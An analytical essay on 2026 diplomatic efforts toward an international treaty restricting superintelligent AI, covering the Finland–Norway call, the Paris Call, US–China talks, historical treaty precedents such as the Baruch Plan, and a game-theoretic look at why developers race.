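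Governments also doubt that the United States and China would follow. Two days before the September call, President Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested an international supervisor for powerful AI, modelled on the IAEA, and says he wants both countries in it. Djeffal likes the idea but warned that Washington and Beijing must see some use in such an institution, or the result would be "paper tigers". Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt an der Oder, said an international body would normally have no enforceable powers of its own over companies and would need states and firms to cooperate.

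Some of this doubt may be self-fulfilling. *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle*, an IPG-Journal essay on military AI, argues that a lack of political will hinders arms control more than any technical problem does. The United States and Russia verified limits on each other's nuclear weapons for years under the New START treaty, which many people had once doubted was possible. Getting there took decades of negotiation and confidence-building, and neither side opened its whole arsenal. On this view, trust between great powers usually comes from negotiation, so it makes little sense for governments to wait for trust first. That is a fair point, but a small state can accept it and still doubt that its own invitation would start negotiations.

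### The Call for Control

Finland and Norway launched their call on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), contains three requests.

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks.
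- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

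The first request is oddly addressed to companies, which can test their own models but cannot make testing mandatory for their competitors. The text does not ask governments to pass a law requiring it. The third request comes closest to a treaty, since an institution with powers of verification would probably need one. But the request is only to "explore creating" the institution, which is two steps short of negotiating its charter. As the Straits Times noted, the call also does not ask anyone to slow down.

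Press counts of the signatories vary. The official page lists 22 names, but President Alexander Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo are both from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. That leaves 20 states: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries and the Commission, presumably because it includes Finland twice. A count of 22 countries also includes the Commission as a country. The Straits Times correctly counted Singapore, the EU and 19 others.

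A president, head of government or foreign minister signed for every state on the list. These officials were senior enough to bind their countries, but they chose a non-binding text. António Guterres welcomed it the same day, according to the Hindustan Times, and endorsed the idea of exploring an institution.

Besides the United States and China, the Jakarta Post listed Britain, France, Japan and India as missing from the original signatories. Although France was absent, Macron himself called for an international AI organisation later that month, in a speech at the Élysée Palace during a meeting with Pope Leo XIV. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, he wanted to keep the best models from being concentrated "in the hands of a few". Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the far-left presidential candidate, praised the proposal. Olivier Faure, the Socialist leader, proposed instead that experts and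 heads of state regularly review AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel and climate conferences.

The idea of a new institution had support well beyond the 20 signatories, and rival French parties backed it in the run-up to an election. Its supporters did not all want it for the same purpose. Macron spoke about both losing control of AI and who gets to own it, and an organisation set up to spread access to the best models could easily end up promoting the technology that a superintelligence treaty would restrict.

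As for A3, the launch resembled the two-sponsor case in the example. Finland and Norway shared the burden of making the call, and 18 other states joined that day, but the burden was negligible.

### The Paris Call

Macron followed with his own initiative on 9 November. He brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and by video link, to continue talks that political leaders and AI executives had begun at Évian. The meeting ended with a declaration called the Paris Call for AI safety and security.

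The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six state signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies and four civil society groups also signed. Five of the six states had already signed the September call, so the only new government was the host's.

The declaration begins with AI's benefits and the groundwork for "safe adoption", then sets out three commitments. Under the first, governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework covers loss of control over the models and misuse, including in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

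The second commitment concerns responsibility. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper that reported the French presidency's account, says developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators, and build in ways to shut a model down. Policymakers promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Signatories also undertook "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". This is the strongest wording in the declaration, but it gives developers nothing to comply with in countries whose authorities have not established or recognized such standards.

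The third commitment is to share information. Signatories will strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. They will also study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, the closest the Paris Call comes to proposing an institution.

Several governments took part without appearing on the list of signatories. The French presidency named the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary among those attending. Macron announced in a post that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", but the published list does not support that claim. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reproduces the post in full. Global News counted Japan among the first endorsers, but the Canadian government's list of 9 November, which remained open to additions,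 did not include Japan.

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, hinted at why a government might hold back. She supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The article also notes that the French communiqué set no timetable or sanctions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* likewise found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

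Fewer states signed in November than in September, but this does not show that support fell, because some states may never have been asked. Germany, Australia and Singapore, for example, were not on the French presidency's list of attending governments.

The Paris Call is more detailed than the September text, and according to the French presidency it is the first of its kind to include company commitments. But it is further from a treaty. Companies and campaigners signed it alongside states, and it builds on national rules and voluntary cooperation. It does not include the September text's suggestion of an institution that could verify what developers do.

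### Whether declarations lead to law

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the effort is misdirected. Commenting on the September call, he told the news agency AWP, in a report published on cash.ch, that he welcomed the wish to protect society, but that politicians were losing control of companies and had mistaken this for losing control of a technology. He said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. In his view, the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European legislation and the laws against computer intrusion, and by making developers liable. He said the irresponsible behaviour would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

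Spielkamp is right about the timing. Even the landmine ban, the usual example of a fast treaty, took almost two and a half years from Canada's invitation to entry into force. Governments can also use more existing law than the talk of new institutions might suggest. Hahn reports that since late August ChatGPT has counted as a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act, a status that brings extra duties to assess and reduce risks.

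But existing laws against computer intrusion apply only once a system has broken into a network, and liability applies only once someone has been harmed. Neither forbids a company to train a more capable model. If nobody could control a system once it existed, punishing its makers afterwards would do little good, although the threat of prison might make them more careful beforehand. Because enforcement and treaty-making involve mostly different officials, a government can prosecute a company while its diplomats negotiate, and experience of enforcement would probably improve the treaty.

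Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris Call, but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary promises had not worked before. He thinks such a statement signals where the Canadian government stands on AI but cannot replace regulation.

The best argument for declarations is that some have led to treaties. The Oslo declaration on cluster munitions led to a treaty, and Austria's pledge on nuclear weapons led to a UN resolution to start negotiations. A declaration lets a government find out who its allies are before it commits much, and gives people at home a promise to hold ministers to. The work promised in Paris could also help a later treaty. States would find it easier to write rules about dangerous capabilities if they already measured them in the same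 way, and to trust each other's reports if they had been exchanging them for some time.

However, the Oslo declaration promised a treaty and set a date for it, and the Austrian pledge aimed for prohibition. The AI texts of 2026 do not promise a treaty or aim for prohibition. They are closer to the declaration on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI from an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed it, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain. Its broad, agreeable principles attracted nearly three times as many states as the September call, but no treaty talks followed.

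Declarations can also take the place of law. The Paris Call lists its predecessors, among them the G7's Hiroshima process, the safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul, and the September call. The list may show steady progress, or only repeated expressions of support for earlier texts. A later text marks progress if it adds an obligation or a deadline. The Paris Call contains more detailed promises than the September call, but no deadline.

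### Pressure from parliaments

Campaigners have also tried to persuade governments through their legislatures. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel has put forward a bill, and in the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have made a proposal. A group of Canadian lawmakers has campaigned for their government to take up the cause. By early September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in both Britain and the United States that sought to ban the technology.

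The first of two obstacles to a bill of this kind is getting it passed. British MPs can introduce bills without the government's backing, but few become law because ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable. In the United States, a bill must pass both houses of Congress and then get either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The current president has promised to protect the AI industry.

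The second hurdle is that in all three countries the executive, not the legislature, conducts diplomacy and decides whether to propose a treaty. The US Senate can refuse consent to a treaty and the UK House of Commons can delay ratification, but only after the text is finished. A British statute could order ministers to seek negotiations, but it could hardly make them put in a serious effort. Congress can urge a president to negotiate, but presidents have long treated such instructions as advice.

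Parliaments can still push governments to act, as the Dutch parliament did when its government joined the nuclear ban talks. A national ban could also change a government's interests, because a country that had stopped its own companies would want other countries to stop theirs. Something similar happened with ozone-damaging chemicals. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing them in 1978 and later pushed for the international limits that became the Montreal Protocol.

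The three governments have so far shown little sign of adopting the lawmakers' aims. Canada signed both of the year's declarations, neither of which proposes a ban. Britain did not sign either one when it was launched. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, joined the Paris meeting remotely and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. His office's account of the meeting mentioned both cooperation on risk and AI's promise in treating cancer and dementia.

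In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Libnanews reports that Burnham intends to put AI at the forefront of its discussions, and that he wants to advance international standards while encouraging useful applications. Britain will have a lot of influence over the agenda as host, and could ask the other members to back treaty talks elsewhere. But the G20 is a poor place to negotiate a treaty, because it works by consensus and its leaders issue political statements. Burnham also has not said that he wants a treaty.

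### Whether any state has asked for a mandate

A request for a negotiating mandate is easy to recognise, because a government has to propose a resolution to open talks, as Austria and its partners did, or invite other governments to a treaty conference, as Canada and Norway did.

The public record up to early December 2026 shows no government sponsoring a superintelligence treaty. The September call came closest, since it was addressed to UN member states and mentioned verification. Macron and Wildberger have each asked for an institution without proposing talks to create it. A government may have sounded out its allies in private, or circulated a draft at the UN that the press didn't report.

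In September 2025, more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and other experts signed a petition for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (Semafor, *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*, 2025). A few weeks before that deadline, states had not agreed to begin negotiations.

We would expect this if A3 were true, but we would also see it if governments were still making up their minds or sincerely preferred testing and incident reports to a prohibition. Of these explanations, only A3 describes a problem of burdens and benefits that a partner could solve. Finland and Norway have already shown that sponsors can find each other and that 18 more states will join them in supporting a text that places almost no burden on them. No one has yet asked those 20 governments to endorse a conference date.

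## Whether a champion can succeed without the United States and China

If the governments behind the September call agreed on a conference date, they would meet without the United States and China, the two countries whose companies are most likely to build superintelligence. Some campaigners want to win over those two countries first. Others would begin with middle powers, meaning states with diplomatic or economic weight that do not lead in frontier AI, and bring in the two superpowers later.

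### The superpower-first argument

The case for beginning at the top runs as follows.

- C1. Superintelligence built anywhere would endanger people everywhere.
- C2. Most of the computing power needed to build it is in the United States and China.
- C3. A treaty does not bind states that stay out of it.
- C4. So a treaty without the United States and China fails at its main task.

Guerreschi, president of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, also concludes that a perfect treaty signed by 100 nations "won't matter" unless the United States and China sign it too.

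C1 is plausible if nobody can control a superintelligence, as MIRI believes, because an uncontrolled system with internet access would not stay in the country that built it. But C1 is specific to superintelligence. A treaty against lesser dangers, such as untested models that help criminals break into banks, could do some good even if only half the world joined.

C2 is roughly right for now. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. But American companies also build abroad, where host governments can regulate what happens on their own territory. In 2025 OpenAI announced data centre projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, which both signed the September call a year later. That influence may not last. On 20 November 2026 President Trump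 said he would forbid American companies to build data centres outside the United States, though he admitted he had not yet discussed this with his advisers, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

C3 is correct as a statement of law, but members of a treaty can still put pressure on outsiders through trade.

Even if all three premises hold, C4 covers only who must be in the treaty by the time it has to work, not who should propose it. Guerreschi argues for a superpower sponsor by adding two predictions, that Xi Jinping is unlikely to agree to a treaty led by others and that Trump "surely won't". Those may be good guesses, but they are about two particular men, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

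### The middle-power argument

Supporters of starting without the superpowers usually accept that the superpowers must join eventually. Guerreschi himself wrote in 2024 that the approval of the veto-holding powers should be "the end goal and not the starting point". On this view, smaller states start the talks, their treaty sets a norm that outsiders find awkward to ignore, and they use their control of key technology and markets to put states that stay out at a disadvantage.

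The landmine and cluster munitions bans show that smaller states can start talks and finish a treaty text. The landmine ban is also the best evidence that a norm can take hold without the major powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, the open trade in mines nearly stopped, and most of the countries that made them stopped. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's research arm, recorded about 25 casualties a day from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013. In 2014 the United States announced that it would use antipersonnel mines only on the Korean peninsula, although later presidents loosened and tightened that policy.

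Mine clearance and the end of several wars probably explain part of the fall in casualties. The norm also failed where a holdout thought it had a strong military reason to use mines. Russia has laid them across Ukraine in huge numbers since 2022.

A bigger difficulty is that, if C1 is true, a single builder of superintelligence is enough to endanger everyone. Each landmine adds to the total harm, so a country that stops laying them spares some people whatever its neighbours do. Suppose, as an invented example, that over some period American developers have a 50% chance of building superintelligence, Chinese developers 30%, and everyone else together 5%. Suppose also that these chances are independent and that treaty members comply. Without a treaty, the chance that somebody builds it is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.95), or about 67%.

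| States that join | Chance that somebody builds superintelligence |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| All except the United States and China | 65% |
| All except the United States and China, whose own chances each fall by a fifth | 54% |
| All except China | 30% |
| Only the United States and China | 5% |

A treaty among all countries except the United States and China hardly changes the total by itself. It does more if it makes those two slower or more reluctant, so the middle-power argument depends on how much influence members would have over them. The assumption that the two act independently is also doubtful, since an American halt could lead China to relax or to hurry.

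A norm against superintelligence would have to influence governments that care far more about the technology than they did about landmines. In a September post quoted in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*, Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" A norm might still affect engineers, investors and voters, but nobody has measured how much.

### Chip-making machines and market access

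Several middle powers control technology that frontier AI requires. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on German mirrors and lasers. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the fast memory used with them. In his 2024 plan, Guerreschi wanted Taiwan, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to join early so that the superpowers would depend on treaty members as much as members depended on them.

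A government can use ordinary export controls, requiring a licence to sell a machine abroad and refusing the licence if the buyer's country has not joined the treaty. This can work, because the Netherlands has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. But it withheld them at Washington's urging, and using the same controls against the United States would be much harder.

One reason is that these countries and the United States depend on each other. ASML makes the light sources for these machines in San Diego, and the United States claims the right to control foreign products that contain American technology. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also rely on American military support. Taiwan also could not easily join any treaty, because it is not a UN member and few states recognise it.

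Another problem is that refusing to sell or service lithography machines would probably take years to reduce the computing power available for training. A country that loses access to new machines keeps the ones it has, along with the chips already in its data centres. The refusal is therefore a reasonable way to enforce a long halt, but it would probably be too slow to stop a project that is nearly finished.

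Restrictions also push the target to find substitutes, so a threat to cut off supplies may give more leverage before anyone carries it out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under licence, as it tried to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind.

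In principle, one indispensable supplier is enough. The Dutch government could stop sales of Dutch machines without South Korea's help. But it would lose the sales and face retaliation alone, an unusually expensive case of the free-rider problem described in the previous section. A group could share some of the losses, but of the countries mentioned here, only Germany and the Netherlands signed the September call.

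Restricting market access is more promising against companies. The EU, with about 450 million people, could bar AI products from any developer that broke the treaty's limits anywhere in the world. A company with many European customers would have to weigh those sales against building a model that exceeded the limits. The threat would have little effect on a state military project or a company with nothing to sell yet. It would also invite a trade dispute with the United States, since Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies.

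Middle powers may use their resources to develop advanced AI rather than to promote a treaty. At the UN in September, Macron said that nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to develop an advanced open-source model (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*). This would make the participating countries less dependent on Washington and Beijing, and perhaps freer to sponsor a treaty, but it would also create another group of frontier developers for the treaty to restrain.

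### The Baruch Plan

A superpower has sponsored a treaty of this kind before. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up.

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to control atomic energy. Its members were the eleven countries then on the Security Council, plus Canada. Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, oversaw a report on what the United States should propose. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, developed much of its reasoning. The report argued that inspection alone would not be enough, because a peaceful nuclear industry does many of the same things as a weapons programme. It therefore proposed that an international authority run the dangerous activities itself,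 starting with the uranium mines.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the proposal. Baruch kept the proposed International Atomic Development Authority, which would own or manage all atomic activities that could lead to a bomb, and license and inspect the rest. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the control system was working. Acheson thought the punishment clauses added nothing and would almost certainly put off the Soviet Union.

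Baruch presented the plan on 14 June. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would sign a convention outlawing atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto.

The dispute over inspection was largely about who had to take the first risk. The United States would not disarm until inspectors could work inside the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders would not open their country, or hand their mines to an authority in which American allies had a majority, while only the Americans had bombs. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. Soviet scientists were meanwhile working on their own bomb, which they tested in August 1949.

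On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and by the middle of 1948 the negotiations had failed.

The episode is strong evidence that one superpower's sponsorship is not enough, even when it alone has the weapon. Soviet leaders had reason to see the plan as a way to make the American lead permanent. Chinese officials might see an American proposal to freeze AI at its present level the same way, since American companies would keep the best models and the most chips.

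Guerreschi's remedy is a majority vote, which was one of the things the Soviet Union objected to. An assembly that could outvote the Soviet Union would have adopted a treaty in 1946, but the Soviet bomb programme would have continued outside it.

The comparison has limits. Historians still disagree about how sincerely either government wanted a deal, and Stalin might have rejected any plan. The failure of a proposal by one side is also weak evidence about a proposal that both sides make together. The United States and the Soviet Union did begin signing treaties to limit their nuclear arsenals in 1972, when each had many weapons and neither was far ahead.

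### A campaign that tried both routes

Guerreschi named his coalition after the Baruch Plan because he hopes to succeed where it failed. He first sought a treaty through middle powers. Under his 2024 plan, as few as seven states could start an open assembly, which the United States and China could join only together. Early members would share in a new international AI laboratory. He estimated the long-term costs of the laboratory and the treaty organisation at $15 billion or more, which would come from sovereign funds and private investors.

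The laboratory would mainly develop AI that people could control, but would also run a sizeable research programme on "safe and beneficial superintelligence" in case competitors came close. A government that joined to prevent superintelligence could therefore have ended up paying for an attempt to build it. Promising a share of the laboratory's profits would probably have made recruitment easier while partly undermining the plan's purpose.

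A month after the coalition launched in December 2024, Guerreschi (2025) warned in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* against leaving the treaty's design to the United States and China. He argued that outsiders could not judge the progress of such talks until a finished text appeared, and that other states would refuse to obey strict bans they had no part in writing. Both points still apply to any deal between the two countries.

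By the end of 2025, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI had made what its fundraising page called a "major strategic pivot from broad state engagement to targeted influencer persuasion". It reasoned that Trump was the "bottleneck", since Xi had called for global AI governance since 2023, and that about a dozen people might be able to persuade him. The targets included Vice President JD Vance, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, the investor Peter Thiel, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Pope Leo XIV. The coalition wrote a 356-page memo with a profile of each target and arguments tailored to him. It also planned to point out to Trump that he was born on the day Baruch presented his plan.

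All the figures for what the campaign achieved are its own.

| Item | What the coalition reports |
|---|---|
| Funding received | $70,000: $60,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $10,000 from Ryan Kidd |
| Spending | About $7,500 a month |
| Unpaid work | About 2,000 hours |
| Contacts from its October 2025 US tour | More than 85, including 23 officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind |
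| Access to its targets by autumn 2026 | "Working channels" to four of twelve |
| Money sought | $30,000 for 90 days, then about $800,000 for 18 months |

The funding total may be out of date, because an update from earlier in 2026 mentions notice of a further $45,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. At the stated rate of spending, $70,000 would last a little over nine months, and Guerreschi has written about long gaps between grants. The contact numbers are harder to interpret, because a "working channel" could mean a close adviser who returns calls or an acquaintance who once forwarded a letter.

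The coalition published an open letter to Trump in May 2026 and held a first roundtable in Washington in September, which it then turned into private consultations. In its reports, it names member NGOs, advisers and donors, but no government that has agreed to sponsor the treaty. It reports neither seven founding states for one route nor a White House commitment for the other.

I would be wrong to treat this as a fair trial of either strategy.

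The campaign shows how far an NGO's access can grow without any state's support. But with one full-time employee, it is too small to establish that seven governments would never have agreed, or that nobody could persuade Trump.

### MIRI's wartime alliance

MIRI also wants the United States and China to lead. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) uses military history to explain why rivals would accept a burdensome agreement with each other. It defines a defensive military coalition as one that forms to defeat an urgent external threat, and gives examples of enemies who joined one. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, allied with the Soviet Union against Hitler. The essay argues that if leaders thought superintelligence was as dangerous as the Nazis, they would have to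 set aside their rivalry.

In the political scenario, one of the two governments is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to pause. Some companies and states remain hostile because they hope for unlimited wealth and power. Threats will not deter all of them, so the coalition has to make it physically impossible to build superintelligence by unsafe methods. MIRI expects this to cost much less than the Second World War, which at its peak took more than 40% of America's annual output.

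MIRI prefers the analogy of a coalition to that of nuclear non-proliferation, which mostly stops a weapon from spreading to more countries but lets existing owners keep theirs. MIRI's proposed agreement would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. A coalition is also temporary, and its members can plan during the emergency for what comes afterward, as the Allies did for the world's financial system at the Bretton Woods conference in 1944.

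The essay concedes that a critic could say the threat is not clear, not external and perhaps not something anyone can defeat. The first objection is serious. Britain and the Soviet Union became allies only in 1941, after Germany had attacked them both. In 1939, when an alliance might have deterred Hitler, their talks failed and Stalin signed a pact with him instead. MIRI's list omits failures of this kind. The Greek league is a better precedent because it formed before Xerxes arrived, although Persia had already invaded nine years earlier.

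The threat would also be in a different place. Wartime allies faced an outside enemy and could largely leave each other's armies alone. In an AI coalition, the dangerous projects would be in the members' own countries, and each member would have to let the other check that it had stopped its own. The wartime analogy is good evidence that deeply hostile states can cooperate, but it gives less reason to expect them to do so in time.

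### The American refusal and the talks with China

By mid-September 2026, Trump had called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, Gulf News reported in *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. He said the government would encourage the technology rather than rein it in, and would leave any problems to the Justice Department.

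China's government sounds more willing. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. In July Xi urged international cooperation and said that no single country should dominate AI. But China did not sign the September call either, and a government can support oversight in general without accepting inspectors, as the Soviet Union did with atomic weapons in 1946.

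Trump agreed to talk to China about AI in the same week as his UN speech. Trade negotiators from the two countries had already discussed AI by 21 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. It also promised another exchange by November in the announcement, which is quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

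The American name for the dialogue is misleading, because the dialogue covers AI in general. Trump had decided that American documents should use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese versions side by side, and the Chinese version uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

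*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a November speech by Bessent. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The incident channel would let either government warn the other promptly.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, TVN24 reported, and Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

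None of this limits what either country may build. Bessent said that the military understanding would not affect their competition, and three days before the meeting the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents in foreign data centres. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi similarly agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but no treaty came of it in the following two years.

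The talks may still help a later treaty. Officials who warn each other about incidents have to agree on what counts as one, and a treaty would need the same definitions. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their nuclear hotline, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments into wanting both agreements, so the hotline itself contributed only a little to the treaty.

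Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at December's G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Progress was slow even on matters much simpler than a superintelligence treaty. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that the American and Chinese militaries were still trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

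Trump's autumn speech supports Guerreschi's prediction that Trump would not join a treaty led by others, but his willingness to deal with Xi directly suggests that he is more likely to accept a bilateral agreement than one negotiated at the UN. Even so, he offered China a way to exchange warnings, while the coalition needs him to accept a halt. His promise to "only encourage" the technology makes him unlikely to sponsor one.

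### Who starts and who finishes

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests a way to combine the two routes. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons and belonged to no military alliance, raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN General Assembly in 1958. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, kept raising it, and in 1961 the Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution calling for an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union then did most of the drafting and presented identical texts in August 1967. States signed the treaty in 1968.

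Aiken's persistence put the idea on the agenda, and the superpowers provided the political force behind it. They had an obvious incentive, since the treaty stopped other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons and required the superpowers only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. A superintelligence treaty would require the two leading powers to stop their own development. In return, each would get the other's restraint, which a government would value highly if it feared superintelligence but not much if it expected to win the race.

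A middle-power champion would also have to decide when its treaty takes effect. If the text requires American and Chinese ratification, either country can delay it indefinitely. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force because 44 named states, including the United States and China, must ratify it first. If the treaty can take effect without them, its first members will be countries that were unlikely to build superintelligence anyway.

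Drafters could have members begin at once with incident reports, inspections of their own data centres and joint rules on chip exports, and have the ban on large training runs take effect only once the United States and China joined. This would avoid asking Canada or France to shut down their own AI companies while American ones carried on, but the treaty's most important promise would have no effect until then.

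## Why a developer would stay out or join

A superintelligence treaty would mainly restrict a handful of companies, whichever governments start it. According to Argument B, these companies will stay out because joining would reduce their freedom and secrecy (B1) and gain them little unless their rivals join too (B2), and they cannot count on their rivals (B3). A small worked example helps to show when that prediction follows, and the statements that companies signed in 2026 are a rough test of it.

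### Racing and holding back

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race ahead or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one developer's payoffs in invented units, and the other developer faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

If its rival holds back, a company gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so both companies race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to AI developers.

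In this version, trust doesn't help, because a company would do better by racing even if it were certain its rival would hold back. B2 and B3 describe a milder problem, in which a company would hold back if it could count on the others to do the same.

Fear of the technology can produce that milder problem. Suppose a company decides that winning the race might well end in disaster, which lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. The company now does better to hold back if its rival holds back, but it still does better to race if its rival races. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is more than 80%.

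That is a lot of confidence to have in one competitor, and it is harder to be that confident that several will all hold back. If a company has five rivals, each independently 95% likely to hold back, the chance that all five hold back is about 77%.

The threshold also depends on what the company fears, so two executives who are equally afraid of superintelligence can reach opposite conclusions. If the company thinks a two-way race is dangerous as well, and values that outcome at 1 instead of 2, it needs to be only 67% sure that its rival will hold back. But if it thinks a careless rival would cause a disaster that it could have prevented by getting there first, it might value holding back alone at −1. With the race still valued at 2 and the other numbers unchanged, it would need to be about 86% sure.

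A law works differently because it can change the payoffs directly. If racing carried a penalty worth more than 2, holding back would be the better choice even in the original table, whatever the rival did. This protection from rivals is probably the best commercial reason for a developer to want a treaty, but it applies only to rivals the treaty covers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes in a post that less careful companies in countries outside the treaty could undercut companies inside it, and that this threat would lead companies to lobby their own governments not to join. The team's remedies include banning imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty and giving members access to supervised computing power.

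Real developers also watch each other and can change course, so restraint is less risky than it would be if each had to choose once without knowing what the others would do. This is less reassuring if a lead of a few months could decide the race.

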